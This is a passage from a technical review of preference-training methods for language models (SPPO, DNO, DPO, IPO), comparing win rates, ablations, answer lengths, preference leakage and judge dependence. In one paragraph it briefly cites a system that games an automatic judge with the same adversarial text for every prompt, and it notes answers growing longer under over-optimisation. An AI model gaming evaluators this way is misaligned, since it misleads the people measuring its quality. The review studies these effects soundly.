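| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The raw win rate hardly changed after round three, while answers became two-thirds longer. There were only enough prompts for three rounds, so later rounds presumably reused them, and this repetition may have contributed to the decline along with PairRM's errors. Whatever the cause, SPPO's separate targets do not prevent over-optimisation, and its steady rise in the original experiment is partly due to stopping at three rounds.

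For Mistral, the paper's best penalty for diverging from the original model combines two KL divergences. The reverse KL, the usual choice, averages over the trained model's responses, and the other averages over the original model's responses. With this penalty, the length-controlled score rose from 23.16% in round one to 27.91% in round two and 35.44% in round three, about six points above the best round of the replicated SPPO. The final score rose from 38.77% to 43.66% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 50.54% to 51.83% for Gemma-2-2B.

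These gains come from tuned penalties, while SPPO itself ran with its default settings. For Mistral, the paper compares several divergences at several strengths. Reverse KL alone reached 34.21%, while a chi-squared penalty reached only 29.97%. Reducing the weight of the second divergence from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the best result from 35.44% to 32.24%.

It is also unclear from the formulas why the penalty should matter so much. Its reverse-KL part is 0.5 times the squared log-ratio against the original model. In the first round the original and current models are the same, so a response with log-ratio x and target t contributes

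(x − t)² + 0.5 × x²

This has its minimum at x = t / 1.5, so in that round the penalty only shrinks every target by a third, as a smaller eta would. In later rounds it pulls responses back towards their original probabilities, but the pull is weak at SPPO's eta of 1000. For a response whose log-probability has fallen by 20 nats since the start, the penalty adds an upward push of 10, while a win rate of 0.9 adds a push of 400. Repeated runs and a comparison with SPPO at other values of eta would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty itself.

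For the choice between SPPO and DPO, the paper adds little, because it copies its DPO results from Wu and colleagues.

### DNO's original gains

Rosset and colleagues report that DNO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33%, but the first figure is raw and the second is length-controlled. With length control for both, the win rate rose from 10.76% to 33.05%. This run used six rounds and about 600,000 prompts, ten times as many as UltraFeedback contains. Without preference training, two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning raised the starting model from 10.76% to 15.90%. On MT-Bench, the six-round model scored 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88.

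Their experiments on UltraFeedback alone are better for comparing methods:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO, four epochs | 19.49% | 18.22% | 7.38 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.59% | 24.97% | 7.48 |
| DNO's pairs in a single pass | 18.58% | 18.28% | 7.70 |

DNO leads offline DPO, which trains on the dataset's existing responses, by 3.1 points with length control and 6.8 without.

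For the last row, Rosset and colleagues collected all the pairs from DNO's three rounds, shuffled them and trained the initial model on them once. The length-controlled score fell by four points, so the pairs alone do not explain DNO's result. Training in rounds seems to help, perhaps because each round's pairs then come from the model being trained on them. The version trained once scored higher on MT-Bench, but that benchmark is less reliable because it has only 80 conversations.

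### The 2026 re-implementation

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of DNO, with GPT-4o as the teacher and the AlpacaEval judge. They used two opponents, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613, so their scores are not comparable with those above. These are the main results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
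|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 2,237 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.01% | 43.04% | 61.44% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57% | 44.66% | 64.87% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32% | 48.26% | 70.18% | 3,786 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02% | 37.58% | 66.40% | 2,173 |
| SPPO | 31.28% | 34.22% | 45.85% | 2,241 |
| Online DPO | 29.92% | 32.55% | 42.21% | 2,076 |

The recipe therefore works outside the team that invented it, but how soon DNO pulls ahead of offline DPO depends on the opponent. It takes one round against GPT-4o and three against GPT-4-0613. DNO's answers are also much longer. With Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 as the starting model, the score rose from 6.77% to 18.44%, while the average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

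In the table, SPPO ended slightly below the starting model. Tsai and colleagues don't conclude from this that SPPO doesn't work, because they tuned only the learning rate for SPPO and online DPO, and tried only two values. Across their experiments, choosing between those two values changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. Both values were at least ten times the rate that Wu and colleagues used. That published rate might not have worked either, because Tsai and colleagues trained small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, which usually calls for a higher rate. Wu and colleagues gained 11 points with Mistral and 16 with Llama 3, so unsuitable settings are a more likely cause of a run with no gain than a fault in the loss.

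### Teacher answers and reused pairs

Two parts of DNO have nothing to do with win rates: the teacher's answers and the pairs reused from earlier rounds. Tsai and colleagues removed each in turn, in a separate set of runs with Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
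| No teacher answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always chosen | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs where the teacher's answer won | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
| One sample per prompt instead of five | 44.90% | 39.68% | 3,251 |
| Fine-tuned start, with reused pairs | 44.92% | 45.14% | 4,342 |
| Fine-tuned start, without reused pairs | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

Removing the teacher's answers lowers the length-controlled score by 6.9 points, more than half of the 12.2 points that the full procedure gained over the starting model. The resulting score is about equal to offline DPO's. Removing the reused pairs lowers the score by 9.9 points, based on the two runs that started from the same fine-tuned model. These losses overlap, so they can't be added together.

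The number of samples per prompt matters little. With one sample instead of five, the model learns only from comparisons between its own answer and the teacher's, and it has about a tenth as many pairs, yet its length-controlled score is a point higher. A single sample provides no estimate of a response's win rate against the model's other responses, so most of the practical gain appears to come from the teacher and the handling of data rather than from approximating the game.

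Training also works better when the model's own answers can be chosen over the teacher's. Always marking the teacher's answer as chosen lowers the score by 8.7 points, and using only the pairs that the teacher won lowers it by 5.9. Rosset and colleagues found the same order in their own runs. By the third round, many of the model's answers rate higher than the teacher's, so always favouring the teacher trains the model against these better answers.

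The raw win rates support the conclusions much less strongly. Without the teacher's answers, the raw score drops by only 0.9 points, and always choosing the teacher's answer raises it slightly. The conclusions thus depend on the length adjustment, which gives odd results here. The one-sample run and the run that always chose the teacher's answer have almost the same average length, yet the adjustment raises the first run's score by 5.2 points and lowers the second's by 6.8, which reverses their order. This may not be an error, because runs with similar average lengths can have very different spreads of length. But Tsai and colleagues have not validated the adjustment for answers as long as these.

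Differences in implementation can change the score as much as removing a component. The full procedure scored 45.32% in the main run and 43.90% in the ablation run, and the raw scores differed by 6.5 points. In the separate pipeline for the rating-gap sweep, the version with the usual gap scored 37.7%, as low as some of the versions with a component missing. Each configuration ran once, so the ablations are better evidence that teacher answers and reused pairs are worth keeping than of how much each contributes.

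### Judges that also teach

In the re-implementation, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, judged the benchmark and served as one of the opponents. Its answers were the chosen responses in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round. Training may therefore have made the models both better and more like GPT-4o, and a GPT-4o judge could reward both changes.

Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who measured this effect, known as preference leakage. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and between 3% and 9% when the judge and the generator were only from the same model family. Those figures come from other settings, so they can't be subtracted from DNO's results.

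As a check, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with Llama 3.1 70B. The raw score against GPT-4o barely changed, from 48.26% to 47.45%, but the length-controlled score fell from 45.32% to 40.13%. The drop could mean that Llama's ratings were worse or that GPT-4o, as judge, favours models trained on its own ratings. The check is incomplete because GPT-4o remained the judge and the team did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers for these runs.

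In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo was teacher, rater, opponent and judge, so the trained model could have learned the judge's preferences directly. Wu and colleagues' comparison of SPPO, DPO and IPO is less exposed to this problem, because PairRM supplied the training signal and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The models therefore had no direct way to learn the judge's preferences.

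Using an outside judge still leaves the question of which one. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the source of preferences. Their method prepares for errors in those preferences by training against the worst case within a set distance of PairRM's judgements. Three models that took no part in training then compared its summaries with those of Nash-MD, an earlier method for the preference game:

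| Distance allowed for in training | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The first version has the higher win rate when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge, but the second leads by 24 points when Nemotron-3 is. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the reversal. Ahmed and colleagues did not test SPPO, DNO or DPO, but gaps of two to six points between those methods could easily depend on the judge too.

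High scores are also weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. Tsai and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 416, which is statistically a tie. It also scored above Llama 3.1 70B. They interpret this as a result under one protocol, not a ranking of the models, and cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which a system that returned the same adversarially written text to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

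All these SPPO and DNO runs started from models released in 2023 or 2024, with at most 8 billion parameters. Even Tsai and colleagues, who published in late 2026, did their training in 2024. Newer models could change the results, particularly for DNO, whose teacher has to write better answers than the model being trained. Imitating weaker answers can make a model worse, as in Tsai and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline, where ten epochs on top-rated UltraFeedback answers, many of them from weaker models, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 31.71% to 24.01%.

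### Likelihoods and answer quality

The argument for SPPO's loss is that controlling each response's likelihood leads to better answers. However, the clearest likelihood curves come from Yuan and colleagues, while the clearest benchmark comparison comes from a different experiment by Wu and colleagues.

The comparison between SPPO and IPO in Wu and colleagues' experiment is the best available test of the link. With hard labels, SPPO's pairwise loss is half the IPO loss plus a penalty on common shifts, so a difference in results could show the penalty's effect. SPPO scored 8.5 points higher than IPO. It still reached 28.26%, compared with IPO's 20.06%, when it estimated win rates from only the selected pair instead of five samples, so the extra samples were not the main reason for the gap. But SPPO also used soft labels and its own tuned settings, and IPO's answers had become much longer,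 and any of these could explain part of the difference.

Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift runs do not settle the question because their scores followed no clear pattern. Pipano and colleagues' longer DPO runs do not settle it either, because overtraining could also explain their results.

A cleaner experiment would train on the same pairs with the loss

(a − b − 1)² + w × (a + b)²

where a and b are again beta times the two log-ratios. Setting w to 0 gives IPO, and setting it to 1 gives twice SPPO's pairwise loss. With beta, the learning rate and the number of steps held fixed, several values of w would show whether a stronger penalty on common shifts improves the answers. The experiment would need likelihood curves on held-out pairs, several training runs for each value, and judges that played no part in training or tuning. It would also need more test prompts than AlpacaEval has. At win rates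 near 30%, a two-point difference between two independently evaluated models reaches two standard errors only with about 4,200 prompts.
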